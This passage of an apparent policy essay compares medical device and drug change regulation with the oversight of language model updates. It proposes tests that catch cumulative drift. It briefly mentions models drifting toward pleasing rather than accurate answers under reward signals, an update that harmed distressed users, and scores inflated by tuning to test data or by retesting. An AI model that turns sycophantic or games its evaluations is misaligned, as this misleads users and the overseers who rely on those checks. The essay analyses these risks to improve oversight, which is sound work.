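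In later work, Zhalechian and colleagues trained a statistical model on more than 31,000 applications. Given one device that was later recalled and one that was not, the model rates the recalled device as riskier about 78 per cent of the time. The number of recalls among the predicates was one of its most useful inputs, especially if the recalls were recent, and the predicates' age also helped. The researchers propose clearing the safest applications automatically, rejecting the riskiest and sending the rest to experts. They estimate, by applying this policy to past applications, that it would lower the recall rate by about a third and the FDA's workload by 40 per cent.

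### Predicates for AI devices

Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, use the term **predicate creep** for repeated clearances that each allow a slightly different technology or use. They traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, to a network of 50 devices under 15 of the FDA's product codes, including those for operating tables and surgical gauze. In their account, the robot came more from combining several well-understood tools into a new kind of machine than from many tiny steps.

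Something similar happens with AI medical software. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) covers products cleared between 2019 and 2021 and finds that more than a third descended from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a survey of products for intensive care, lists three whose predicates were meant for other conditions, parts of the body and types of image. An algorithm that finds one disease well may be poor at finding another, even if the rest of the software is identical.

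Devices also become predicates quickly. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 machine-learning devices authorized in 2024. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and about two-thirds of the predicates used AI themselves. Hospitals therefore have little time to find a fault in one device before it becomes the predicate for another. Only 29 per cent of the public summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of ill patients a device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it correctly clears). Without these figures, outsiders can't check whether accuracy has fallen along a chain.

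So far there is little direct evidence of harm. The 2023 study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. But Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that, among 903 AI devices, those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a program finds 90 of every 100 tumours in a set of test scans. Its maker releases an update if it finds at most one tumour fewer than the version before. The first update may find 89, the second 88, and the twelfth 78. In general, if each release may be worse than its predecessor by a margin *d*, then after *n* releases:

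largest possible loss = *n* × *d*

With a margin of 1 point and 12 releases, the program can lose 12 points without failing a comparison. If its maker instead compares every update with the original, the total loss cannot exceed the margin, *d*, so no version can fall below 89, however many there are.

A 12-point drop is the worst case. If each update is equally likely to raise or lower the score by exactly 1 point, most of the changes cancel out. The average change after 12 updates is then zero, and the typical distance from the starting score is about 3.5 points (the square root of 12). The chance that all 12 updates lower the score is 1 in 4,096, but there is still about a 19 per cent chance that the product ends at least 4 points lower, well outside a 1-point margin.

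Statisticians who work on drug trials call this kind of decline **biocreep**. A new drug passes a non-inferiority trial if it is worse than the existing one by no more than a set margin, so each drug in a series could pass while being slightly worse than the one before, until the last barely works. Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated such series in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (2010) and found that biocreep was rare, except when the older drug's effect had changed since its own trials.

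That is reassuring for drugs, but less so for language models. Competing drugs usually come from different companies, each with its own reasons for hoping that its drug is better. A model's updates come from one developer, which may use similar reward signals each time. If those signals favour pleasing answers over accurate ones, successive updates will tend to lose accuracy. An average loss of half a point per update adds up to 6 points after 12 updates, yet every update could pass a test that allows a 1-point loss.

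### The case for the 510(k) route

Defenders of the route can point to its speed. Among the AI devices of 2024, the median review took 151 days through 510(k) and 372 days through De Novo, the route for moderate-risk devices that have no suitable predicate. Patients get small improvements sooner, and a new company can compete without repeating every study its rivals have done. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked on the recall study with Everhart, said in a University of Minnesota research brief that the process "energizes innovation and competition", though she wanted more guidance on risky predicates.

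Most cleared devices are never recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall rate of 6.2 per cent for plastic surgery devices between 2008 and 2023, and only 0.3 per cent had a class I recall. Nearly all devices come through 510(k), so we can learn very little from the figure critics often cite, that 71 per cent of the devices recalled over safety concerns between 2005 and 2009 had taken that route.

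Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, made a better comparison, using 28,556 devices. Those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the risk of a serious recall. These higher risks mean that a full review leaves many faults undiscovered, not that it makes devices more dangerous, since premarket approval is for devices that were dangerous to begin with. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reported that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved in the last decade had had serious recalls.

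Recall rates also have limits as a measure of safety. If a company quietly stops selling a product, as many mesh manufacturers did, that product may never be counted as a recall.

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, agreed with the critics in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). It objected mainly to the legal standard. In a passage that Zhalechian and colleagues quote, it argued that the 510(k) process can't become an evaluation of safety and effectiveness while equivalence to any previously cleared device is enough for clearance. It recommended that the FDA replace the process.

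I think the Institute was right about the standard, but its objection matters much more for some devices than for others.

A slightly altered toothbrush needs little more than a comparison with the old one, but a permanent implant also needs evidence that the first device in the chain was sound.

### Better predicates

The FDA has tried several ways to improve the choice of predicate. In 2012 Jeffrey Shuren, then head of its device centre, complained that the law forced the agency to accept a predicate, even one that had been voluntarily recalled, unless the agency or a court had ordered it off the market. Congress passed a law that year which, according to RAPS, addressed the loophole less directly than campaigners had wanted.

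In 2018 the FDA considered publishing a list of devices whose predicates were more than ten years old, to push companies towards newer ones. Everhart and colleagues' finding on age suggests this could have backfired by steering companies away from devices with a long record. A more promising change came in 2019, when the agency began letting manufacturers of some well-understood devices meet fixed performance criteria instead of comparing their product directly with a predicate. Fixed criteria can't drift, but writing them requires enough knowledge of the device.

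The FDA's draft guidance from September 2023 recommends choosing predicates that perform at least as well as expected and have no design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems. The recall studies support that advice, but companies don't have to follow guidance. The agency's new quality rules, in force since 2 February 2026, bring its requirements for company records closer to an international standard but don't change how companies choose a predicate.

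### Two comparisons for each model update

A developer that refreshes a language model should compare it with both the predecessor and the reference version, because each comparison misses something. Take a model that scored 80 on a test of medical advice when it had its full review, and suppose the developer accepts a loss of 1 point:

| Version | Score | Against predecessor | Against reference |
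|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80 | | |
| First update | 84 | +4 | +4 |
| Second update | 87 | +3 | +7 |
| Third update | 80 | −7 | 0 |

The third update passes against the reference, but users will get noticeably worse advice than they did the week before, which only a comparison with the predecessor shows. If each update had instead lost 1 point, the decline would have shown up only in the comparison with the reference.

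The release should not go ahead if the updated model performs worse than the reference by more than the margin, because it is then worse than anything the reviewers accepted. If it performs worse than its predecessor, the developer should at least have to explain what the update improved in exchange.

An AI developer that has kept the reference version's weights, prompt and settings can run it again on today's tests, whereas a device company can't implant a 1970 hip in today's patients for comparison. The developer should rerun the reference version rather than reuse its old scores, because the test questions or marking method may have changed since.

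### When a reference is out of date

A reference version stops being useful if reviewers discover that it had a serious fault, because matching it then proves no more than matching the abandoned hip implants did. It also stops being useful when people start using the product for something else, as surgeons did with hernia mesh. A model that reviewers approved as a writing aid is a poor standard for one that gives medical advice. The same problem arises when the new version can do things that the reference couldn't. If the reference could only answer questions and the new model can send emails, there are no earlier results to compare the emails with.

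When a reference is out of date, the current version should get a full review and then become the new reference. The international aviation regulators want a similar condition for their reference type design. A developer should decide whether a reference is out of date before seeing how the next update performs. Otherwise, it could avoid failing a comparison by choosing a weaker reference.

Replacing the reference can also allow drift to return. If the tumour program has a full review after every fourth update, and each new reference may be 1 point worse than the last, the program can lose 3 points over 12 updates. To prevent this, every update should have to meet a fixed minimum as well as pass the comparison. With a minimum of 88 tumours in every 100, no update could fall more than 2 points below the original score, whichever version its maker chose as the reference.

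## Matching the review to the risk: drug manufacturing changes

After choosing a version to compare with, reviewers have to decide how closely to examine a change and whether the company may release it before they finish. The FDA's rules for drugs base both decisions on the harm the change could do. The rules cover changes in the factory as well as to the medicine.

### Why regulators control the process

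Chemists can check fairly easily that two batches of aspirin contain the same molecule. This is much harder for **biological drugs**, most of which are large proteins grown in living cells. The cells attach sugar chains to the protein, and the protein can misfold or clump. Laboratory tests measure only some of the properties that matter in the body, so two batches can pass the same tests and still act differently in patients. According to *Clinical and regulatory perspectives on biosimilar therapies and intended copies of biologics*, subtle changes in manufacturing can alter a biological drug's safety, its effectiveness and the chance that a patient's immune system will react to it.

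For this reason, a drug's approval also covers its ingredients, equipment and production steps. A company may have to report a change to any of them even if the finished product still meets its specification. Training a language model raises the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, and standard benchmarks mostly missed the extra mistakes these models made. A developer should therefore record and grade changes to the training as well as test the resulting model.

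### Four routes for a change

A **supplement** is an application to change something in an already approved drug or its manufacture. Section 314.70 of the US drug regulations, which appears in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (an NDA is a new drug application), provides three kinds of supplement and a lighter route for minor changes:

| Route | Potential to harm the drug's quality | Example |
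|---|---|---|
| Approval before the company sells the changed drug | Substantial | Replacing an inactive ingredient |
| Notice, then a wait of at least 30 days | Moderate | Using different equipment to finish a protein drug on a larger scale |
| Notice with immediate effect | Categories that the FDA chooses | Adding a test that gives more assurance of purity |
| Mention in the next annual report | Minimal | Replacing a machine with one of the same design |

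The FDA introduced an earlier version of this system in 1985, reasoning that some changes are much more likely than others to affect a drug's safety or effectiveness. "Quality" here is shorthand for the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity and potency, as far as these affect its safety or effectiveness.

The review route depends on the risk to the medicine, not the size of the change. A company that removes even a brief step from a sterile filling process needs approval first, because germs might get into the medicine. A company that replaces a large machine with another of the same design can usually report the change in its annual report. Moving a drug from glass to plastic packaging needs prior approval if the new material might add impurities, but putting the same number of tablets in a bigger bottle doesn't need it.

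The 30-day wait gives the FDA time to check how the company graded the change, but the full review can take longer. If the FDA says within the 30 days that the change needs prior approval or that information is missing, the company must wait to sell the changed drug. Otherwise, the company can start selling it while the review continues. If the FDA later rejects the supplement, it may order the company to stop selling the changed drug.

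Even for a minor change, the company must assess the effects before it sells the drug made with that change, and must include its test data in the annual report. This is stricter than the rule for medical devices, where a company can record a change in a memo that it keeps on file and the FDA may never read. The FDA can also approve a drug company's tests in advance, which may qualify a later change for a less demanding review process.

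### Safety changes that take effect at once

If a company learns of a new side effect, it can usually add a warning to the body of the label as soon as the FDA receives the supplement. It can add a quality test on the same terms. Delaying these changes would leave patients at risk, and the changes are unlikely to hurt anyone.

But the immediate route doesn't cover every change a company makes for safety. A new formula generally needs prior approval even if the company adopted it to remove a hazard, because the new formula may introduce another. The company can ask the FDA to speed up the review for public health reasons.

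AI developers could use the same distinction. Adding a warning to a chatbot's answers is like adding one to a drug's label, while retraining the model to behave more safely is closer to changing the drug's formula. If that retraining is urgent, it should get a faster review, but it shouldn't skip review.

### Established conditions

The regulation requires a company to report changes to each "condition established" in the drug's approval. It isn't always obvious which of the many details in an application count. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common guidelines, addressed this in its Q12 guideline. The company proposes a list of **established conditions**, the parameters it considers necessary to assure quality, and the regulator accepts the list or asks for revisions. The company must report any change to an item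 on the list and handles other changes under its own quality system.

Suppose a tablet maker shows that mixing the powder for between 10 and 30 minutes produces the same tablet, but that the drug breaks down if the powder is slightly damp. Moisture would go on the list with a strict limit. Mixing time could be left off the list or given a wide range, so engineers could change it from 15 minutes to 20 without telling the regulator.

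This rewards a manufacturer for studying its process, because better evidence can mean fewer reports. But the manufacturer will leave an important parameter off the list if it doesn't realise that the parameter matters. This danger is greater for AI developers, who know much less about which details of training affect which behaviours.

### Comparability for biological drugs

Makers of biological drugs regularly change their raw materials, move to new factories or increase production. Repeating the original clinical trials each time would take years and expose patients to experiments of little scientific value. ICH's guideline Q5E instead asks for a **comparability** exercise, in which the manufacturer compares the drug before and after the change and starts with the cheapest and most sensitive evidence:

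1. Laboratory tests compare the structure of the protein, its sugars, its electrical charge and the amount that has clumped.
2. Tests on cells, or similar biological tests, check that the protein still does its job.
3. If doubt remains, the manufacturer adds animal studies or clinical trials.

The guideline, which *Authorized manufacturing changes for therapeutic monoclonal antibodies (mAbs)* (2016) quotes, requires the two versions to be "highly similar" but not identical. Existing knowledge must also be good enough to predict that any remaining difference won't make the drug less safe or effective. *Scientific Justification and Policy Recommendations to the US Food and Drug Administration* points out that manufacturers can bring in new buildings, equipment and process settings without a new trial of effectiveness if the laboratory comparison succeeds.

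The 2016 study counted manufacturing changes to monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins designed to attach to one particular target in the body. European regulators had authorised 404 changes for 29 of these drugs by October 2014. The median drug had 11 changes. Infliximab, which treats arthritis and bowel disease, had 50, and one recently approved drug had none. On average, each drug had 1.8 changes a year, fewer than GPT-4o had in its first year.

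Of the 404 changes, 22 were high risk, 286 moderate and 96 low. Here too, larger changes weren't necessarily riskier. Adding a factory for the finished product could be low risk, while widening the limits on a test during production could be high risk. Egis, a drug company, funded the study and employed its authors, who use the counts to argue that doctors can trust regulators' judgement of biosimilars (near-copies of biological drugs). The counts come from public documents and don't show how many changes affected patients.

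Some changes can be detected in the product. *On the achievable consistency of glycan distribution in biomanufacturing of therapeutic mAbs* describes a sudden shift in the arthritis drug etanercept, in which the share of one sugar pattern fell from 50 to 30 per cent, probably because of a manufacturing change. The drop was well outside ordinary variation, since antibodies whose makers had not deliberately changed the process varied by no more than about 4 per cent over five years. But researchers predicted no effect on patients, and regulators left the drug on the market.

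That prediction depended on long experience of how sugars affect these proteins. An AI developer who sees a model's answers become 20 per cent longer has no comparable knowledge for predicting what else has changed, and so has less reason to stop after the cheap tests.

A comparability exercise that checks each version only against its predecessor can't reveal cumulative drift, which is a concern for a drug with 50 changes.

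### Eprex and the new stabiliser

Eprex is a manufactured form of erythropoietin, the hormone that makes bone marrow produce red blood cells. Doctors in Europe began using it in 1988 for patients whose diseased kidneys no longer made enough of the hormone. The formula included albumin, a protein from human blood, as a stabilizer. In 1998 the manufacturer replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80, a detergent-like substance, and the amino acid glycine. *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation* attributes the change to concern that albumin might transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease.

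More patients then began to develop pure red cell aplasia. Their immune systems made antibodies against the drug, and these antibodies also blocked the patients' own erythropoietin. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red cells, and they needed blood transfusions.

Doctors had reported only three cases linked to this type of drug in its first few years, according to *Pure red cell aplasia and anti-erythropoietin antibodies in patients on hemodialysis*. The number rose after 1998 and peaked in the early 2000s. *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* reports that more than 90 per cent of the patients had taken Eprex, nearly always by injection under the skin. Between 1998 and 2003 the rate among kidney patients on Eprex reached 4.5 cases per 10,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient treated for one year). Estimates for rival products were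 no higher than 0.2.

In 2002 European health authorities told doctors to stop injecting Eprex under the skin of patients with chronic kidney disease, because some had developed a severe anemia called pure red cell aplasia. The manufacturer later switched to syringe stoppers with a protective coating, and the anemia became rare again.

Researchers have proposed two main explanations, which *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* sets side by side:

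- Polysorbate 80 dissolved substances out of the uncoated rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, and these substances provoked the immune system into attacking the drug.
- The new formula was less stable when warm, so the protein may have changed shape or clumped, and the immune system treated it as foreign.

Both could be true. The decline in cases doesn't settle the matter, because the coated stoppers arrived at about the same time as the restriction on injections and closer attention to safety. If the stopper explanation is right, the stoppers were an area affected by the change of stabiliser, and someone who tested the new stabiliser in a glass flask would have found nothing wrong.

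A clinical trial would probably have missed the problem too. If the manufacturer had given the new formula to 1,000 kidney patients for a year, it should have expected only 0.45 cases even at the highest reported rate, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 64 per cent. A harm this rare usually becomes visible only when many people use the product and somebody is collecting reports, so a limited release with close monitoring is useful even after good tests.

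### Levothyrox and the average volunteer

Levothyrox contains levothyroxine, a synthetic version of a thyroid hormone. The difference between too low a dose and too high a dose is small, so doctors adjust each patient's dose using blood tests. In 2012 the French medicines agency asked for a more stable formula because the amount of hormone varied between batches and over time, according to Prescrire, a French journal on medicines. The manufacturer, Merck, kept the active ingredient and replaced the inactive ingredient lactose with mannitol and citric acid. About 2.2 million patients in France switched to the new tablets between March and June 2017.

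Merck had first run an **average bioequivalence** trial, which tests whether two products deliver nearly the same amount of drug into the blood on average. Each of 204 healthy volunteers took a single large dose of each formula on separate occasions. Researchers measured the hormone in the volunteers' blood for 72 hours to calculate total exposure, then divided the average exposure on the new formula by the average on the old one. European rules for drugs that need such precise doses require the 90 per cent confidence interval for this ratio to lie between 0.90 and 1.11. *Levothyroxine*, a post on a forum for bioequivalence specialists, gives a ratio of 0.993 and an interval from 0.956 to 1.032, which is well within those limits.

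Within 13 months of the launch, 31,411 patients had reported side effects, about 1.4 per cent of those who had switched. Their symptoms included dizziness, cramps, headaches and hair loss. Of the 1,745 patients with hormone tests from before and after the switch, about two-thirds had normal thyroid function, 23 per cent had too little hormone and 10 per cent had too much.

Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019), in *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations*, argued that the trial was designed to answer the wrong question. Average exposure can stay the same while individual patients' exposure changes a great deal. If one patient's exposure falls to 0.8 times its old level and another's rises to 1.25 times, the average ratio is 1, because bioequivalence trials use the geometric mean (√(0.8 × 1.25) = 1). The first patient may now be getting too little hormone and the second too much.

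The team used Merck's data, which the French agency had published, to calculate a ratio for each volunteer. It did this twice, once after subtracting the hormone already in the volunteer's blood, as European rules require, and once without subtracting it:

| Exposure on new formula ÷ exposure on old | Volunteers, own hormone subtracted | Volunteers, all hormone counted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 40 | 2 |
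| 0.8 to 0.9 | 32 | 17 |
| 0.9 to 1.11 | 67 | 170 |
| 1.11 to 1.25 | 26 | 15 |
| Above 1.25 | 39 | 0 |

When the volunteers' own hormone was subtracted, only a third of them had ratios between 0.9 and 1.11. Concordet and colleagues suggested that healthy people may partly compensate for a changed dose by making less hormone themselves, which patients with little or no thyroid function can't do.

They wanted regulators to consider **individual bioequivalence**, meaning that each person gets a similar exposure from both products. The statisticians Anderson and Hauck had proposed it around 1990. The FDA adopted it in guidance in 2001, according to *Bioequivalence*, but no regulator has made it a general requirement.

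### The replies to the reanalysis

In *Comment on “Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations”*, Merck scientists Munafo, Krebs-Brown and colleagues (2019) responded with a simulation. They simulated 10,000 people for whom the two formulas were identical and added a 10 per cent error to each blood measurement. After they subtracted the natural hormone, 66 per cent of the simulated people fell outside the range, almost the same as the 67 per cent in the trial.

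The subtraction explains why, because about two-thirds of the hormone measured after a dose was the volunteers' own. Suppose the true total is 90 units, 60 natural and 30 from the tablet. If a 5 per cent error raises the measured total to 94.5, subtracting 60 leaves 34.5 units, which overstates the tablet's contribution by 15 per cent. Dividing one such figure by another spreads the results further.

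This is a strong objection to the most striking number in the reanalysis, but it doesn't explain everything. When Munafo and colleagues counted all the hormone, fewer than 5 per cent of people fell outside the range in the simulation, compared with 17 per cent in the trial, so something besides measurement error varied between the two occasions.

Dutch regulators and academics offered an explanation for that too in *Pharmacokinetics and Generic Drug Switching* (Glerum, Neef and colleagues, 2020). They argued that the body absorbs different amounts of the same tablet on different days, and cited research on several other drugs in which exposure varied about as much when people took one product twice as when they switched products. Ordinary variation is therefore a likely cause for levothyroxine as well, though this research isn't direct evidence about the new formula.

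The trial couldn't separate these possibilities because each volunteer took each version of the tablet only once. In a replicated trial, each person takes both versions twice. If someone's exposure is 100 and 102 on the old tablets and 130 and 132 on the new ones, the switch has raised it. If the results are 100 and 130 on the old tablets and 102 and 132 on the new ones, that person's exposure varies from day to day.

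*Why Were More Than 200 Subjects Required to Demonstrate the Bioequivalence* (2019), a second paper by Concordet's team, recommended a replicated trial as a minimum for such drugs and objected to the size of Merck's trial. Most bioequivalence trials have 24 to 36 volunteers. The team drew repeated samples from the data and calculated that a trial with 24 people would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of passing. Merck needed more than 200 volunteers because exposure varied by 23.7 per cent within the same person, compared with an average of 9.3 per cent in nine other levothyroxine trials.

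Krebs-Brown, Munafo and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on*, correctly replied that a larger trial gives a more precise answer. If the true average difference is outside the limits, the chance of wrongly passing is at most 5 per cent however many people take part. But a precise average doesn't show how much individuals vary, so Concordet's team was right to look at the variation separately.

None of this shows what caused the symptoms, and Concordet and colleagues said in a reply to other critics that they had never claimed to explain them. Publicity may have played a large part. People who expect a new tablet to make them ill sometimes feel ill as a result, which doctors call a nocebo effect. A compulsory switch also makes people more likely to report symptoms they would otherwise have ignored. Researchers have blamed media attention and inaccurate information for a rise in reports after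 a similar switch in New Zealand in 2007 and 2008.

A French study compared about a million patients who took the new formula in 2017 with a matched group who took the old one in 2016. By the end of the year, about 20 per cent of those on the new formula had stopped taking it, against 3 per cent of those on the old one. The difference is large, but reading about the complaints also gave some patients a reason to stop.

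The evidence therefore doesn't prove that the new formula harmed a particular group, but the trial couldn't have ruled out such harm. France could have reduced the risk by planning blood tests for patients after the switch and letting those who did badly return to the old tablets. The old formula, sold as Euthyrox, was due to leave French pharmacies in 2025, but Coucke-Haddad (2025), in *Lévothyrox : l’ancienne formulation disponible jusqu’en 2028 !*, reported that it would stay on sale until the end of 2028.

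### Averages and individual users

Judging an AI update by its average user rating can hide harm in the same way, as the case of GPT-4o illustrates. Suppose an update makes answers 2 points better for 95 of every 100 users and 20 points worse for the other five, who are in distress. The average rises by 0.9 points, so the update looks like an improvement.

The developer should therefore also count how many users got much worse answers, and report results separately for the people most at risk of harm. But Merck's objection applies to this count too, because some answers will look worse by chance. The developer could tell which differences come from the update by running each question several times on both versions, just as a replicated drug trial gives each volunteer both versions of a drug more than once.

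## Approving changes in advance

A company that expects to change a product can ask the regulator to approve the change in advance. The regulator reviews a plan that describes the change and the tests the changed product must pass. If the regulator approves the plan, the company can make the change later without applying again, as long as the product passes those tests. This suits an AI model that its maker expects to retrain every few months, because the company and the regulator need to agree on the tests only once.

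US drug rules already allow a version of this. A manufacturer may submit a **comparability protocol**, which describes a type of manufacturing change, the studies the manufacturer will run and the results the drug must achieve. Suppose the maker of a protein drug expects to open a second factory. It could agree with the FDA in advance on how closely the sugar patterns on the protein from the two factories must match. Once the FDA has approved the protocol, the company might only have to give 30 days' notice before selling the drug made at the new factory, instead of waiting for approval.

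The equivalent for medical devices, a **predetermined change control plan**, removes the need for a new application altogether.

### From a proposal to a statute

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA's system for devices assumes a product will stay largely the same after the agency evaluates it. AI software fits that assumption poorly. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting companies describe planned changes in their first application, and in December 2022 Congress added the idea to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 515C.

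The section applies to devices whether or not they use AI. A company can skip the new filing that a change would normally require if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, instructions for users, and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended after a change.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

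### Which changes qualify

The description should list a limited number of specific changes, each of which the company can test. It should also state how often updates will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The device must keep its intended use. Within that limit, the FDA expects plans to cover better performance from retraining on new data, new sources of the same kind of input, and better results for a particular group of patients.

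The guidance illustrates the boundary with invented devices:

| Device | Covered by its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A claim that it can predict a crisis before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Images from a thermal camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
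| Ventilator software | Better settings for patients with one condition | The same improvement, checked against a different standard from the one in the plan |

The monitor's maker retrained the model to make it more sensitive, then noticed that the model could also predict crises. Because the plan contained no method for testing predictions, the maker has to file before it can advertise them. The ventilator example shows how strict the arrangement is, since the change was in the plan and only the method of checking it was different.

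Plans can include updates that software makes automatically, though the FDA suggests setting limits on these updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan does not let a device learn on its own, or its maker replace the model, without restriction.

### The protocol and the impact assessment

The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release the update. The company must keep its test data away from the people developing the model. Otherwise they could tune the model to the test, and its score would overstate how well it works on new patients.

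The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. A language model developer needs the same two comparisons. The tests should also cover performance that the company didn't mean to change but the update might affect. The release plan should explain how the company will tell users about the update and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA also asks whether the company can return devices to an earlier version.

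In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually, then considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect is.

### A fracture detector that fails an update

Suppose a company sells software that marks broken wrists on X-rays. Its approved plan allows it to retrain the model once a year on new images from the same kinds of patients and machines. The plan sets these limits:

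| Per 100 cases | Original | Limit | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures found | 92 | At least 90 | 91 | 94 |
| False alarms on healthy wrists | 12 | No more than 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Fractures found in children | 90 | At least 88 | 89 | 84 |
| Result | | | Released | Not released |

Each update may also find no more than 2 fewer fractures per 100 than the version in use. (A real plan would include statistical tests to allow for chance.)

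The first update misses one more fracture per 100 than the original but raises fewer false alarms, and it stays within every limit. The company releases it, updates the instructions, tells hospitals and files the results in its own records.

The second update is better on average but worse for children, perhaps because most of the new images came from a hospital that treats adults. The company must record the failure and keep the first update in use. It also can't lower the limit for children to 84, because a change to the plan normally needs a new application. If the company released the second update anyway, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seize it or go to court to stop sales.

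The company may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan, for example because somebody mislabelled the children's X-rays in the test set. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the final guidance made this clearer than the draft by blocking a release only when the failure is "unresolvable". That is fair to a company whose test was faulty, but it gives companies a reason to look for faults only in the tests they fail.

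If the model really is worse for children, the company can add children's X-rays to the training data and retrain. But repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate model will pass by luck. If a model that is truly below the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, the chance that it passes at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Reusing the same test images is also a problem, because developers gradually learn what is in them. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent this. Recording every failure at least lets an inspector count the attempts.

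One company has already used this approach to retrain Fibresolve, a model that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated model had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The company also had to show that the update was not unacceptably worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set.

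### Drift under an approved plan

Under Section 515C, a rival that names the fracture detector as its predicate in a 510(k) submission must also compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one later changed under the plan. The rival therefore can't benefit from a decline in the detector's performance that the FDA never reviewed.

This protection lasts only until the company's next clearance. If the company later applies to add a feature that wasn't in the plan, it has to summarise the updates it has made, but the FDA doesn't intend to re-examine whether they were adequate. Once the agency clears the device, the updated version can serve as a predicate. Until then, the tests against the original limit how far performance can fall, but only on the measures in the plan. If the company never measured results for elderly patients, several years of decline in that group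 could become part of the new baseline.

### Few companies use the plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers checked the public documents for four elements: the modifications, the protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The documents listed the modifications for 90 per cent of the plans, but mentioned an impact assessment for only 72 per cent and covered all four elements for the same share.

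Other counts differ. Almarie and colleagues found that 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024 had plans, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which covers the period to April 2026, found only 34 radiology AI devices with plans. Since 22 of those were cleared in 2025, at most 12 can date from 2024, fewer than the 15 Almarie and colleagues counted. Poor records may partly explain the discrepancy. For nine of the 34, the FDA's database and the device's public summary disagreed, and the researchers had to resolve the conflict by hand.

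The radiology review also scored each plan's public documents for completeness. Scores ranged from 0 to the maximum of 8 and averaged 5. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring of performance or stated how much decline would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain these details, since companies can keep trade secrets out of public documents, but hospitals that see only the summaries can't check the retraining limits.

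Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and say the barriers remain unidentified. The law firm Ropes & Gray suggests some possible barriers. Companies can't easily tell how many changes, or what kinds, a plan may include, and they have to do a lot of work before knowing whether it will save time. The FDA encourages them to ask for individual advice, which could lead to different answers for different companies. Many companies may also have no use for a plan, because a company that retrains its model once in five years might as well file an ordinary 510(k).

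### The European clause

*Article 43* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, contains a similar rule in paragraph 4. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include those for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

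Recital 128, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes a system's continued learning after release as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A chatbot that engineers retrain and release as a new version doesn't obviously fit that description. The difference may matter little in practice, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment.

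A larger difference from the American system is that providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, so no outside body would approve the planned changes. The clause itself also does not require a comparison with earlier versions. A provider that set loose limits could therefore approve its own future updates, and a regulator might look at them only after something had gone wrong.

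The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Plans for general chatbots

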